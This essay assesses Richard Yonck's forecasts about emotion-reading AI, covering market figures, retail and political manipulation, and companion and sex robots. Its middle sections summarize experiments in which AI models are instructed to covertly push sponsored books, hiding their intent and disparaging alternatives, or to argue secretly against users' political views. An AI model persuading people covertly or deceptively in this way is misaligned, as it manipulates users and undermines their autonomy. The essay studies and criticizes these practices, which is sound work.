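# Richard Yonck on the risks of emotionally aware AI: manipulation, privacy and attachment

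## Richard Yonck, affective computing and the benefits Yonck expects

Richard Yonck is a Seattle futurist who writes about emerging technologies and advises companies on what to expect from them. His 2017 book *Heart of the Machine* is about affective computing, the branch of computer science that builds systems to detect, interpret, imitate or influence human emotion. Companies in the business tend to call it emotion AI. Yonck thinks people will soon interact with computers through emotion, much as they now do through touch and speech, and he expects this to do a lot of good in schools, hospitals and homes. But in *Building Our Emotionally Intelligent Future*, an early 2017 article for American Mensa, he also warns of automated threats to privacy, financial security, autonomy and free will. The harsher phrase "mass control" comes from the publisher's blurb for *Heart of the Machine* on Schweitzer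 Online.

In a GeekWire profile from the time of the book, Yonck said he had spent more than 25 years as a technologist in computing, media and futures work. He runs Intelligent Future Consulting and was for several years the computing and AI contributing editor of *The Futurist* magazine. He also holds a professional certificate in foresight from the University of Houston, which published a notice of the book's success, *Foresight Certificate Program Grad's New Book Captures the Heart of Our Future*. A second book, *Future Minds* (2020), moves from emotion to intelligence in general, and SpeakIn's page on Yonck lists a later novel, *Mindstock*, about AI and media in a post-truth world. Yonck reports on other people's research and gives his view of where it will lead.

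### Picard's starting point

Affective computing began with Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the MIT Media Lab. In Yonck's account, she had worked on many kinds of AI project, and her systems kept failing when they received inputs their designers had not expected. She came to suspect a problem of attention. The programs could not tell which inputs mattered at a given moment, or shift focus when something more important came along, as people and other animals do without noticing. She turned to research on how brains do this, and found that emotion played a part in almost every process she looked at, including attention, assigning value, and forming and recalling memories.

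Someone who smells smoke while writing an email stops writing, because fear changes what matters most to them before they begin to reason deliberately. Picard thought computers need some counterpart to this, which she described to Yonck as a "weighting function that tells them some things matter more than others."

Picard recalled on ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast from the Association for Computing Machinery, that she feared the word "emotion" would ruin her career and chose "affective" to avoid it. The new word also turned out to be broader. It covers interest, boredom and frustration, which she says no emotion theorist listed when she started, and which are surely among the states computers provoke most often. Her 1997 definition, which *Normative Issues of Affective Computing Introduction* repeats, covers any computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions."

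Affective computing covers a broad range of work. Picard first asked what a machine needs internally to judge what matters. Most of the companies that followed her instead built software that infers what the people in front of it are feeling. The argument about how machines weigh what matters doesn't show that a camera can do this. Yonck draws on both ideas, but notes that a device can have some emotional awareness without feeling anything itself.

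### From signal to response

Emotion recognition means using sensors to infer what a person feels from signals such as face, voice, posture, heart rate or skin conductance. In the early 1990s Picard and her colleagues carried some fifty pounds of wearable computers to measure skin conductance, heart rate and whatever else they could with sensors attached to the body. Many of the early companies analyzed faces instead because, Yonck says, people share much the same facial expressions and suitable cameras were already available.

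One of those companies was Affectiva, a spin-off from the Media Lab, whose chief executive described the procedure in an article for the World Economic Forum (2017). The software finds a face in an ordinary webcam picture and marks points on it, such as the corners of the mouth and the tip of the nose. A trained model classifies the pixels around those points as expressions, like a smile or a furrowed brow. The software then maps combinations of expressions to emotions.

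SAP's *Empathy*, an article on emotion AI in business that quotes Yonck at length, traces some of the groundwork to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who did fieldwork in Papua New Guinea in 1967 and later developed a system for measuring facial movement. Models also need labelled examples. Hume AI, a newer company, asks people to label how they feel at different moments in a voice or video recording and then looks for patterns across the answers, according to Every's *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions*. When Yonck wrote, Affectiva already claimed to have collected some 5 million faces from tests of more than 20,000 advertisements and similar material.

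Inferring an emotion from its expression is the least trustworthy step. Picard gives the example of heart rate, which rises when a person walks faster but also when a person stands still and somebody threatening approaches, so her group recorded the surroundings along with the pulse. Faces raise the same difficulty. Psychologists still dispute Ekman's claim that certain expressions mean the same thing in every culture, and the link between a cue and a feeling may vary with the person and the situation. Yonck told SAP that the systems work best under controlled conditions and that noise, poor lighting and odd camera angles still cause problems.

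Once a system has estimated how a person feels, it can act on that estimate. The insurer MetLife uses software that monitors customer calls for a steady rise in the customer's pitch and for two people talking at once. It alerts the agent and grades the call from 1 to 10. By MetLife's own figures, the software has raised customer satisfaction by 13% and improved how often agents settle a problem on the first call by 3.5%. These gains could occur even if the software were wrong about customers' feelings, because shouting on both sides shows that a call is going badly whatever the customer feels. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University attempted more with SARA, an assistant that tracks a person through several microphones and cameras, works out the intention behind what they do and composes a suitable reply. It needed too much computing power for everyday use.

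### The benefits, and the evidence for them

Tutoring is the benefit for which Yonck cites an experiment. Students tutored by a physical robot scored higher on tests than students who had a software voice, an on-screen avatar or no tutor. Yonck offers this as support for machines that can sense and reflect emotion. But as he describes it, the study compared a physical robot with voice and on-screen tutors, so a robot with no emotional awareness might have done just as well.

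Yonck lists early detection of autism among the educational uses but names no study. Picard describes a related use, in which a child on the autism spectrum wears a skin-conductance sensor and learns that the reading climbs before an outburst, which gives some warning and a chance to calm down. The reading hardly needs to be precise, because the child only compares it with their own daily baseline. This helps a child who has already been diagnosed, rather than detecting autism early.

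Yonck says the military is exploring ways to treat, mitigate and even prevent post-traumatic stress, depression and substance abuse, but he claims no results. Elder care has more funding. Japan has many old people relative to its workforce, and its government has invested heavily in robots that do physical work in hospitals, help with physiotherapy or keep people company. Yonck reports that most researchers believe emotional awareness will make such robots more useful, though most robots with that ability had not yet been built when he wrote.

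Yonck's broadest claim is about ordinary interfaces. He argues that people do not want to adapt to computers, and that interfaces have moved steadily towards human habits such as touch, gesture and voice. He thinks emotion is next. A system that detected frustration could change its approach before the user gave up. It might also misunderstand people less. A customer who wants a fix can type much the same words as one who simply likes to rant, and Yonck would have the support bot follow a different script for each. Joshua New's short notice of Yonck's book, *Heart of the Machine*, also identifies user interfaces and communication through computers as areas where Yonck expects gains.

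Yonck's article leaves out the firmest medical success to come out of this research, a wristband that detects convulsive seizures and calls for help. Empatica, a company Picard co-founded, sells the device, which analyses motion, temperature and signals from the nervous system. Picard said in 2024 that it was the only wearable seizure monitor on the market with clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. The wristband does not infer emotion. A seizure either happens or does not, so testers can count correct detections and false alarms. They cannot do the same for frustration or loneliness, which probably explains a good part of why health uses that depend on reading feelings have been slower to prove effective.

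### The emotion economy

Yonck uses the term "emotion economy" for the market he foresees, an ecosystem of emotionally aware devices, software and services. Raconteur's *A new kind of currency* credits him with coining the term. In *Future Reflections on the Developing Emotion Economy*, a guest essay for Affectiva's blog, Yonck (2017) explained why he thinks this market will develop.

Yonck models his forecast on Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation in the 1960s that the density of transistors on a chip kept doubling at regular intervals. The internet required faster chips, but engineers also had to agree on standards, write protocols and build networks, and whole industries then grew on top. Yonck places emotion AI near the start of a similar process, and compares it with the first spreadsheet and word processor for personal computers in 1979. For instance, reading posture and gait was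 still very hard outside the laboratory, but clothes with enough woven-in sensors would let a phone detect how the wearer was standing and match that to a personal profile. Competition drives the process, and each product that meets a need opens a niche for another, especially when companies like Affectiva let outside developers build on their software. Public alarm and regulation might delay the technology, but he doubts they could block it entirely, because someone somewhere will build it.

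The comparison with Moore's law is too favorable to emotion AI. Moore had a quantity to measure, but Yonck names no measure of emotion recognition that doubles or even rises steadily. More sensors produce more signals, but they don't make it any more reliable to infer feelings from those signals. Competition may not solve this problem either, because it rewards whatever customers will pay for, and a shop or an employer that buys a mood detector has few ways to check whether its readings are correct.

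Yonck writes that expectations could exceed what the technology delivers and bring on an "emotion AI winter", in which companies and governments cut their investment before interest revives and a second era begins. This is sensible advice to investors, but because his theory allows for both a boom and a slump, neither would count against it.

### Scenarios and their critics

The Mensa article opens with a scenario, a short fictional account of a possible future used to explore consequences. An android called Alexa Prime strides on stage to host *The Tonight Show*. *Heart of the Machine* also takes up one topic at a time through an anecdote or an invented future, as the reviewer for Library Journal noted. The inventor Ray Kurzweil retells one of these in his consistently warm New York Times review, *How we'll end up merging with our technology* (Kurzweil, 2017). In that story, a father shouts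 at the dinner table that no daughter of his will marry a robot, and she answers that Michael is a cybernetic person with the same rights as anyone.

The neurologist Richard Cytowic was dismissive of *Heart of the Machine* in the New York Journal of Books. He complained that Yonck "repeatedly presents decades' old research as if it were new", and pointed to the first page, where Yonck introduces affective computing as relatively new twenty years after Picard's book on it. Yonck's vision of the future reminded him of *The Jetsons*, and he asked why anyone listens to futurists, given how often they are wrong.

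Cytowic has a point about the dates. Leavitt (2015) had already told readers of the IEEE Computer Society, in *Advances in Affective Computing Expected to be Game Changers in Many Verticals*, that the field was "nothing new." But Yonck is open about the field's age. His Mensa article calls it relatively new and dates it to the mid-1990s in the same sentence. Library Journal's reviewer thought the account of past and present work was the best part of the book. Cytowic is less convincing when he treats it as an error to say that emotions are hard to define, since Picard reports that theorists still argue over which states count as emotions.

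The best reply to criticism of futurists' poor record is that a scenario explores a possible future rather than forecasting one. Yonck told GeekWire that most futurists speak of possible, probable and preferable futures, and that they imagine these early so that people can act in time, as someone in their twenties does by starting to save for retirement. On this reading, the quarrel over Michael is a way to ask what rights a machine might claim, and it would not be refuted if a century passed without robot weddings. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* similarly distinguishes "pop futurists" who predict with confidence from practitioners who admit how little anyone can foresee. Some predictions have also proved right. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* cites guesses from around 1893 that well-to-do homes would have telephones and that people would travel by air.

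In the Affectiva essay, Yonck predicts the emotion economy and then asks, "Why am I certain of this?" He attached figures or dates to his forecasts in two places.

### What became of the forecasts

Yonck told Mensa's readers to expect an affective computing market worth $42.5 billion at the end of 2020, up from $9.3 billion five years earlier. He cited a report by the market research firm MarketsandMarkets, which the firm announced in *Affective Computing Market Worth 42.51 Billion USD by 2020* (2015). He added that several other reports agreed, but some of them may have repeated the firm's numbers, as Leavitt's article does.

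In 2020, MarketsandMarkets' *Affective Computing* put the market at $28.6 billion, a third below the firm's earlier forecast. That figure still implies growth of about 25% a year, compared with the roughly 35% the firm had predicted. The firm nevertheless raised its growth forecast to 37.4% a year, which would take the market to $140 billion by 2025. Warade, in *Affective Computing Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report*, estimates $91.6 billion for 2025, and IMARC Group's *Affective Computing Market Size Share Trends* gives $111.5 billion. An intermediate forecast, in MarketsandMarkets' *Affective Computing Market Worth 53.98 Billion USD by 2021* (2017), also seems to have been too high.

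| Forecast made | Starting size | Forecast size | Later figure for the target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | $9.35bn (2015) | $42.51bn (2020) | $28.6bn (MarketsandMarkets) |
| March 2017 | $12.2bn (2016) | $53.98bn (2021) | about $39bn, if the 2020 figure grew by 37.4% |
| About 2020 | $28.6bn (2020) | $140bn (2025) | $91.6bn (Warade); $111.5bn (IMARC Group) |

A bigger problem is that the totals include much more than emotion AI. MarketsandMarkets counts touch and gesture technology, cameras, storage devices and processors, and in 2020 it estimated that touch-based technology was the largest part. Its list of vendors includes Apple, Intel and Qualcomm. Much of this equipment would sell just as well if nobody used it to infer emotions. A narrower count, AWS Marketplace's *Emotion AI Market Analysis 2025 to 2030*, puts emotion AI at $4.9 billion in 2025, around a twentieth of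 the broader estimates. Yonck was right that the field would grow, but the figures he cited don't measure the emotion economy as he defines it.

His other dated prediction has held up better. In the SAP article, which appeared around 2019 or 2020, he expected digital personal assistants with "increasing emotional awareness" within two to five years, and similar improvements in office and accounting software after that. In May 2024, within that window, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that processes speech directly instead of relying on a transcript, which would lose the speaker's tone. By 2026, according to the blog technology24foryou (2026), hundreds of companies were offering AI companionship apps. However, almost any progress would have fulfilled the prediction about assistants, because the same article describes text sentiment analysis, which sorts messages by mood, as already standard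 in most of them. There is little evidence of accounting software that responds to its user's mood.

Yonck's Affectiva essay described sensors in clothing and cameras linked across a city, but not the language models that companies mainly used to bring emotionally conversant assistants to a mass public. These models work from what people type and say. As SAP's article had explained early on, text has the advantage of being easy to collect, and customers who might object to a camera hand it over without much thought.

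## A shop that reads its customers: emotional manipulation in selling and politics

An unsigned review of *Heart of the Machine*, which the literary agency Mohrbooks reproduces on its rights page, describes Yonck's example of a shop that reads its customers. The shop estimates customers' moods from their posture and facial expressions and looks up what they have bought before. It then shows them pictures of themselves in things they will probably like. The aim, in the reviewer's words, is to "goad shoppers into spending more money." The reviewer also uses the phrase "mass manipulation", which may not be Yonck's.

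Shops have a reason to want an estimate of a customer's mood. In Popular Science's *Seven Ways Technology Will Make The Mall Of The Future Not Suck*, a retail researcher named Burke explains that people in a good mood spend freely, especially on impulse, while people in a bad mood buy what is on their list and leave. Burke imagines a smart watch that shares the wearer's pulse with the shop. A pulse is an ambiguous sign of mood, but the shop only has to guess right often enough to pay for the equipment, because a customer it wrongly takes for cheerful sees an unwanted picture and walks on.

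Purchase history is a more familiar tool, and using more of it does not always increase sales. *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025), a review that draws on studies from around 2014 and 2015, describes an experiment in which Facebook adverts that matched a person's interests drew more clicks than generic ones, but adverts that also matched age, gender and location drew fewer. Another study in the review attributed people's reactions to such adverts to a feeling of vulnerability. A picture of the customer's own body in a new coat is even more personal, so it could easily put people off.

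*Immersive XR That Moves People* (2026) compares an advert shown in immersive extended reality, such as through a virtual reality headset, with a flat version on a screen. The immersive advert raised intention to buy by 2.13 points. It improved both comprehension and empathy, but only empathy helped to explain the rise in intention to buy. This supports Yonck's view that appealing to emotion helps to sell products, though the experiment varied the advert's format, not whether it responded to the viewer's mood.

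### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Salespeople have always read their customers' emotions. A shop assistant might see a man wince at the price of a coat and mention a cheaper one, and the man would probably be grateful. Emotional manipulation means influencing people's choices through their feelings in ways they do not notice or would not accept. Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024) collect several scholarly definitions in *On manipulation by emotional AI*. In all of them, manipulation denies people the freedom to choose, reflect and deliberate. Some focus on hidden methods that exploit a person's weaknesses, and others on whether the influence engages the person's capacity for reflection.

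By these standards, the same picture can be innocent or manipulative. If a customer asks a screen to show her in a coat, the shop is helping her decide. But if the shop waits to show her the picture until she looks tired or dejected, because such customers give in more easily, it is exploiting a weakness she doesn't know it has noticed. Similarly, the shop can use her purchase history to remember her size, which is a service, or to work out that she overspends after a bad week, which gives it power over her.

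Nobody at the shop has to plan this. A program rewarded for sales could find the pattern on its own, and the manager might notice only that sales had risen. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* defends an account on which a machine can manipulate people without anyone intending it, although its influence must tend to bypass rational decision-making. That seems right for the shop, since the tired customer is no better off if the manager meant no harm.

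In 2021 Bakir and colleagues studied what uses of emotion-reading technology people would accept. They held ten focus groups with 46 people in the UK, including separate groups for older, younger, disabled and ethnic minority participants. A moderator led each group through a story in which the technology was used in everyday settings, including a bus station, a hire car and a sales call. Most episodes had both a good and a bad outcome, to avoid pushing participants towards either view.

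Participants kept bringing up manipulation in two settings, although the researchers were not specifically looking for views on it. One was a social media feed that profiled users' emotions and showed them a deepfake of the broadcaster David Attenborough. The other was a toy dinosaur that responded to a child's face and voice. In both cases participants objected to covertly exploiting people's weaknesses, and they thought the feed damaged people's ability to think rationally. In a follow-up survey of 2,068 UK adults, large majorities worried about manipulation in both settings.

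The sales call was not a main focus of these worries, even though the seller in the story had a tool that evaluated the call and offered prompts. Perhaps adults expect a seller to try to influence them and feel able to resist, whereas a child with a toy cannot resist. But the story had no shop like Yonck's, and people's reactions to fiction cannot show whether the technology works. Bakir and colleagues found so few studies of manipulation through faces, voices and bodily signals that they called the potential for it unknown.

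### Yonck's argument from emotion

Yonck's article for American Mensa explains why he expects the danger to be new. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emotion acts before much of our deliberate thought, and it alters decisions, perception and memory.
2. Machines can increasingly read people's emotions and provoke them.
3. Threats to autonomy and free will can therefore become automated and programmable.

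Few people would dispute a modest version of the first premise, and Burke assumes it when discussing impulse buying. But the conclusion needs more, because a feeling that comes first doesn't have to determine the decision. Someone who loves a coat can still look at the price. Yonck's account of Picard's work also poses a problem for his argument. If people use emotion to recognize what matters, it is part of good judgment, and provoking it doesn't necessarily bypass reason. A photograph of a real famine may upset donors and also help them see the situation correctly.

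Farina's version of the argument, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, avoids this problem. Farina assumes that feeling plays an important part in reasoning, and concludes that a system able to recognize and predict emotions accurately could manipulate people and restrict their agency. The threat is then interference with reasoning, whether or not emotion comes before it. Some systems know too little to predict emotions reliably, but Farina treats this as a separate problem that technical progress may solve.

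Emotional language does not reliably influence people. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), researchers showed people AI-written film adverts in a neutral tone and then in a different one. The change of tone had no significant overall effect, though it may have affected some kinds of people.

Yonck's second premise combines the ability to read emotion with the ability to provoke it. Songs and films provoke emotion without reading it, so the new danger is a machine that persuades better because it has read a person's emotions. Wei, Qu and colleagues came close to testing this in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). They had 24 people in virtual reality headsets each argue with a chatbot in four short conversations. In half of these, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants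 did not learn about this until halfway through.

When participants didn't know about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with it and 2.33 without it. Once they knew, the gap shrank to a third of a point. Over the whole study, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without, and the researchers found no clear change in how far opinions moved once participants knew. One participant who knew about the sensing still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

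This is the best evidence here for Yonck's mechanism, but it is still weak. The sample was small, and the chatbot may not have read anyone's emotions correctly. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, which could have been more persuasive whatever the person felt. Wei and colleagues could test this by giving the chatbot a stranger's heartbeat data. If it persuaded people just as well, accurate emotion recognition would not explain the result.

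### Selling without sensors

There is little direct evidence on adverts that adapt to a shopper's detected emotion, but a software shop assistant can steer customers without detecting their emotions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and others talked to an AI model.

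When the AI simply listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, little more than the 22.4% on the search page. When the researchers told it to promote those books, the figure rose to 61.2%. Adding a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered it only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they told the AI to hide its intentions, the figure fell to 40.7%, but hardly anyone could then identify what it was promoting.

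The models didn't read customers' faces or pulses. They used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all the sponsored books, so we can't tell from the experiment how much that language helped. Sales were more closely associated with disparaging the other books, either by adding caveats or by describing them dully. The models also tailored their pitches to what customers had told them. A chatbot can ask people what they want instead of guessing from their posture, as Yonck's shop has to.

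It is less clear whether this harmed anyone. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Only about a third kept the book, and those the AI had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as everyone else. After the researchers explained the trick, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, but most of those who had first chosen to keep it still did. Little was at stake with a free novel, though, and people might feel differently about a loan.

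### Political persuasion and the feedback loop

Yonck said in 2017 that the emotion economy would be exploitable at "personal, commercial, and political levels." In *Futurist Richard Yonck*, a 2021 interview on the podcast Profoundly Pointless, he named "algorithmic influence" as one of his biggest fears. He worried that people would use systems such as social media platforms to manipulate others, to the point of undermining free will. When the host brought up political messages tailored to narrow groups, Yonck agreed that these were a problem but thought feedback loops were worse. In such a loop, a platform shows someone two options, measures which gets more clicks, and tries again with another pair, until the person has become an "optimization problem." Emotional awareness would eventually give such a system more information to use.

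This argument is stronger than the one in the Mensa article because it holds even if machines are bad at reading emotions, as long as they can track clicks. It also fits better with what researchers have since learned about political persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, and 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that let them practice against the AI.

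| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a fundraising firm increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

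The AI received only text. It could have picked up some emotion from people's wording, but its advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

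So a machine can out-argue expert humans without the emotional sensing that Yonck emphasized. His worry about autonomy still applies, but for a different reason. The participants were at least partly deliberating, and the AI gave them more claims than they could check. Personalization may also matter less than he feared. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 participants, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They concluded that training and prompting a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than personalizing its messages did.

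Feelings may matter more when the goal is action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models use eight different strategies to ask people to sign real petitions. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change minds but the worst way to get signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Stirring up emotion worked better than facts, but not as well as helping people plan how they would act or building up from small commitments. A mixture of all the strategies worked best, raising the rate by 23.7 points.

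All these participants had agreed to talk to a persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used the normal chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

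Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a monthly payment of $1,500. The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up the subject, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw it mentioned. Those who saw more of it were no more persuaded. But people with the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and less keen to go on using it.

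Hidden persuasion worked much better in the bookshop, probably because everyone there had come to choose a book, so the AI did not need to change the subject. Yonck's shopper is in the same position, which makes his retail example more worrying than his political one.

A social media feed can show people political content they didn't ask for, but the evidence on its influence is mixed too. Bakir and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers altered people's feeds on Meta's platforms for three months around the 2020 US election. The changes greatly affected what people did online but had no measurable effect on attitudes such as political polarization. The experiments came late in the campaign, when many people had presumably made up their minds.

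Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained and gave it a fixed instruction. The system Yonck described in 2021 would have tracked each person's reactions and kept changing its script until something worked.

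## Companion robots and intimate machines: attachment and simulated feeling

Unlike a shopper, who leaves after a few minutes, the user of a companion machine (a robot or chatbot designed for an ongoing social relationship) comes back day after day and may tell it things nobody else knows. Yonck is mostly hopeful about such machines. In his article for American Mensa, he presents robots that "ward off loneliness" among old people as one of the benefits of affective computing. He doesn't name attachment among the dangers, though he expects some unforeseen challenges.

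The people promoting *Heart of the Machine* emphasized attachment more. An endorsement on the Mohrbooks rights page describes a "sometimes disturbing" future in which machines "ultimately bond with us", and the publisher asks readers to imagine a stuffed animal that responds to a child's emotional state. Neither passage shows whether Yonck thinks a child who loved such a toy would be at risk.

### Sex and marriage

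Intimate machines are companion machines designed for romance or sex. According to Kurzweil, Yonck recounts how every communication technology from the first books to virtual reality has had significant sexual uses, and he expects future technology to enhance sensual experience. Kurzweil reports no alarm about this. The history is good evidence that people will put new media to sexual use, but much weaker evidence that they will fall in love with machines, because few people became romantically attached to earlier media such as erotic novels.

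Yonck tells a story about a daughter who wants to marry Michael, a "cybernetic person". He sets it a few decades from now and presents both her view and her father's, so the story alone doesn't show which he agrees with. *The Machine of Life*, a hostile review in the Washington Free Beacon, reports that Yonck eventually equates people bothered by robot sex with racist opponents of interracial relationships. If so, he sides with the daughter. But the reviewer also admits giving up on Yonck over an argument about cavemen's tools, which seems to come from the book's second chapter, so this account of his conclusion deserves some caution.

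The comparison is weak because bans on interracial marriage wronged two people who could both love and consent. The father and daughter would need to settle whether Michael can do either. The comparison works better against people who object only because such a couple seems unnatural, since opponents of interracial marriage also called it unnatural.

Anita Chandran raises a different objection in an essay for Aifric Campbell's *The Love Makers* (2021), which combines a novel with essays on AI and robotics. Chandran argues that sex robots cater to racial fetishes by offering buyers an imitation of a non-white person without requiring them to meet a real one or question their own assumptions. She also fears that owners who abuse their robots will go on to abuse people. The makers of one robot, Samantha, have programmed it to "refuse" sex, which leaves open whether it could ever consent. Most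 of these harms would fall on people outside the relationship, so they could occur even if the owner were happy and fully informed. But the research Chandran cites on abuse is about voice assistants, not owners of sex robots.

Yonck also welcomes closeness with machines on a larger scale. Kurzweil reports his view that merging with future superintelligent AI is the best way to ensure a good outcome, and Library Journal summarizes his advice as planning for "mutualistic symbiosis", a partnership that benefits both sides. This may explain why he isn't more worried about attachment, since someone who expects people to merge with machines is unlikely to be alarmed when people grow fond of them. But a lonely person's bond with a commercial chatbot is a poor example of symbiosis, because the chatbot may gain nothing from it and the company that owns the chatbot gains a subscriber.

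### Programmed awareness and felt emotion

In the Mensa article, Yonck suggests that a device with programmed emotional awareness might need a higher level of consciousness before it could feel anything. That consciousness could eventually lead to self-awareness and to theory of mind, the ability to model one's own mind and the minds of others.

Suppose a care robot detects that a woman is crying, lowers its voice and tells her that it is sad too. It has recognized her emotion and simulated one of its own, meaning that it acts as though it feels something, whether or not it does. By Yonck's account, the robot could do all this without any internal state resembling sadness.

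He also suggests that emotion could be critical to the development of machine consciousness, as he believes it was in human evolution. He avoids circularity by allowing for an "analog" of emotion that doesn't require consciousness. A machine could have something like Picard's weighting function long before it felt anything, and consciousness might then develop from that. Yonck calls the whole topic highly speculative and doesn't explain how this would happen.

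If Michael feels nothing, the father is wrong to call the marriage an outrage against nature but right that his daughter will be the only one in it. Michael's declarations of love would not show whether he feels anything, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe their feelings. A model can therefore write "I missed you" convincingly whether or not it missed anyone.

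### Whether simulated affection deceives

In his Mensa article, Yonck does not accuse emotional machines of deceiving people. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, comes much closer to doing so in "Never Love a Robot", another essay in Campbell's collection.

Bryson begins by arguing that people should be responsible for the technology they build, own and operate, but that others can hold them to account only if it is possible to find out what a system does and why. A system that allows this is transparent in the ordinary sense, but engineers often use the word to mean the opposite, a system so smooth that users don't notice it. Bryson thinks this smoothness makes it hard for users to judge what they are getting and what they give up in return. She also draws on the UK's Principles of Robotics, which aimed to stop a falsely humanlike or animal-like appearance from deceiving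 users into investing too much time or love.

Bryson argues that this principle conflicts with selling romantic companions. A customer who wants romance, and not just physical stimulation, presumably wants the attraction to be mutual. She believes no machine will ever feel attraction in anything like the way an animal does. The product therefore sells best when customers at least half believe, falsely, that it is attracted to them.

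Her claim that machines have less chance of empathizing with us than we have with insects is stronger than she needs. She infers it from how different their sensors and internal representations are from ours. That difference is a good reason to doubt that a machine feels what we feel, but it doesn't show that the machine feels nothing, and Yonck leaves that question open. Her argument about deception only requires that sellers encourage a belief they have no grounds for.

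Bryson thinks love can involve illusion. She describes human pair-bonding as "a mythologised hormonal trip" that evolution produced to perpetuate the species, and says this should not stop us from valuing it. Her more practical worry is about ownership. A robot lover has cameras and microphones and stores intimate information about its user's health and moods. If it ever connects to a network, its makers, hackers and blackmailers can get at that information. Its makers also decide how devoted or obsessive it will be.

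The AI researcher David Levy predicted human-robot marriages in his 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots*. In Scientific American's *Not Tonight, Dear, I Have to Reboot*, he answers the charge of deception by asking whether someone "lonely and sad and miserable" would not be better off with a robot that acts as if it loved them. He adds, "Does it really matter, if you're a happier person?" Fair Observer's *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Amie, But Loneliness Is Real* (2026) quotes users of AI companions and suggests that their alternative may be no connection at all. But the journalist found these users through online communities for people with AI companions, which would include few people who had tried one and given up.

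Levy's reply is right about some users. A widower who knows that his chatbot is software and enjoys talking to it in the evening is no more deceived than someone who cries at a film. But knowing that a machine is software doesn't stop people from responding to it emotionally. As Pillay recounts in *'We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands'*, Picard found in the late 1990s that people responded well to computers that only simulated empathy. A psychologist quoted in Psychiatric Times (2026) gives an evolutionary explanation: until very recently, "the only thing that talked to you was another human."

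The reply is also weakest in elder care, the setting Yonck likes best. Bioethics Today's *Heartstrings and Hardware* discusses LOVOT, an elder-care robot whose designers gave it warmth, small cooing sounds and eyes that follow a person's gaze to invite affection. Some of the people it comforts will have dementia and may not remember that it is a machine. They can't make the informed choice that Levy's argument depends on, and usually somebody else has chosen the robot for them. Letting them keep it might still be kind if it calms them and visitors keep coming. The danger is that a care home will treat the robot as a reason to employ fewer people.

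Bryson's two complaints need different remedies. A company can use an on-screen notice to tell users that a chatbot is not human, which most of them already know, but that notice doesn't cover what the company has trained the chatbot to do when users want to leave.

### Chatbots came before robots

Yonck's companions mostly have bodies, including the care robots and presumably Michael, who stands at an altar, but the first companions to become common were chatbots on phones. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* credits Replika, Character.AI and China's Xiaoice with hundreds of millions of "emotionally invested users". The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* gives Character.AI 20 million active users a month, so the larger total probably includes many people who signed up and rarely returned. Many people also use general assistants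 as companions. Pillay reports that two-thirds of regular AI users turn to a chatbot at least monthly for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal matters.

The sex robot trade remained small, and the robots were expensive. Realbotix, an offshoot of the company that makes RealDoll sex dolls, became known for Harmony, a talking robotic head that fits on a doll's body. By January 2025 it was showing Aria, a humanoid priced at about $175,000, at the CES electronics fair in Las Vegas, and promoting its robots for companionship and for jobs such as greeting hotel guests. Yonck's claim about communication technology has held up well, since people soon used chatbots for erotic and romantic conversation. But these conversations didn't require a robot's body, and text costs almost nothing to produce.

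### What four weeks of chatting did

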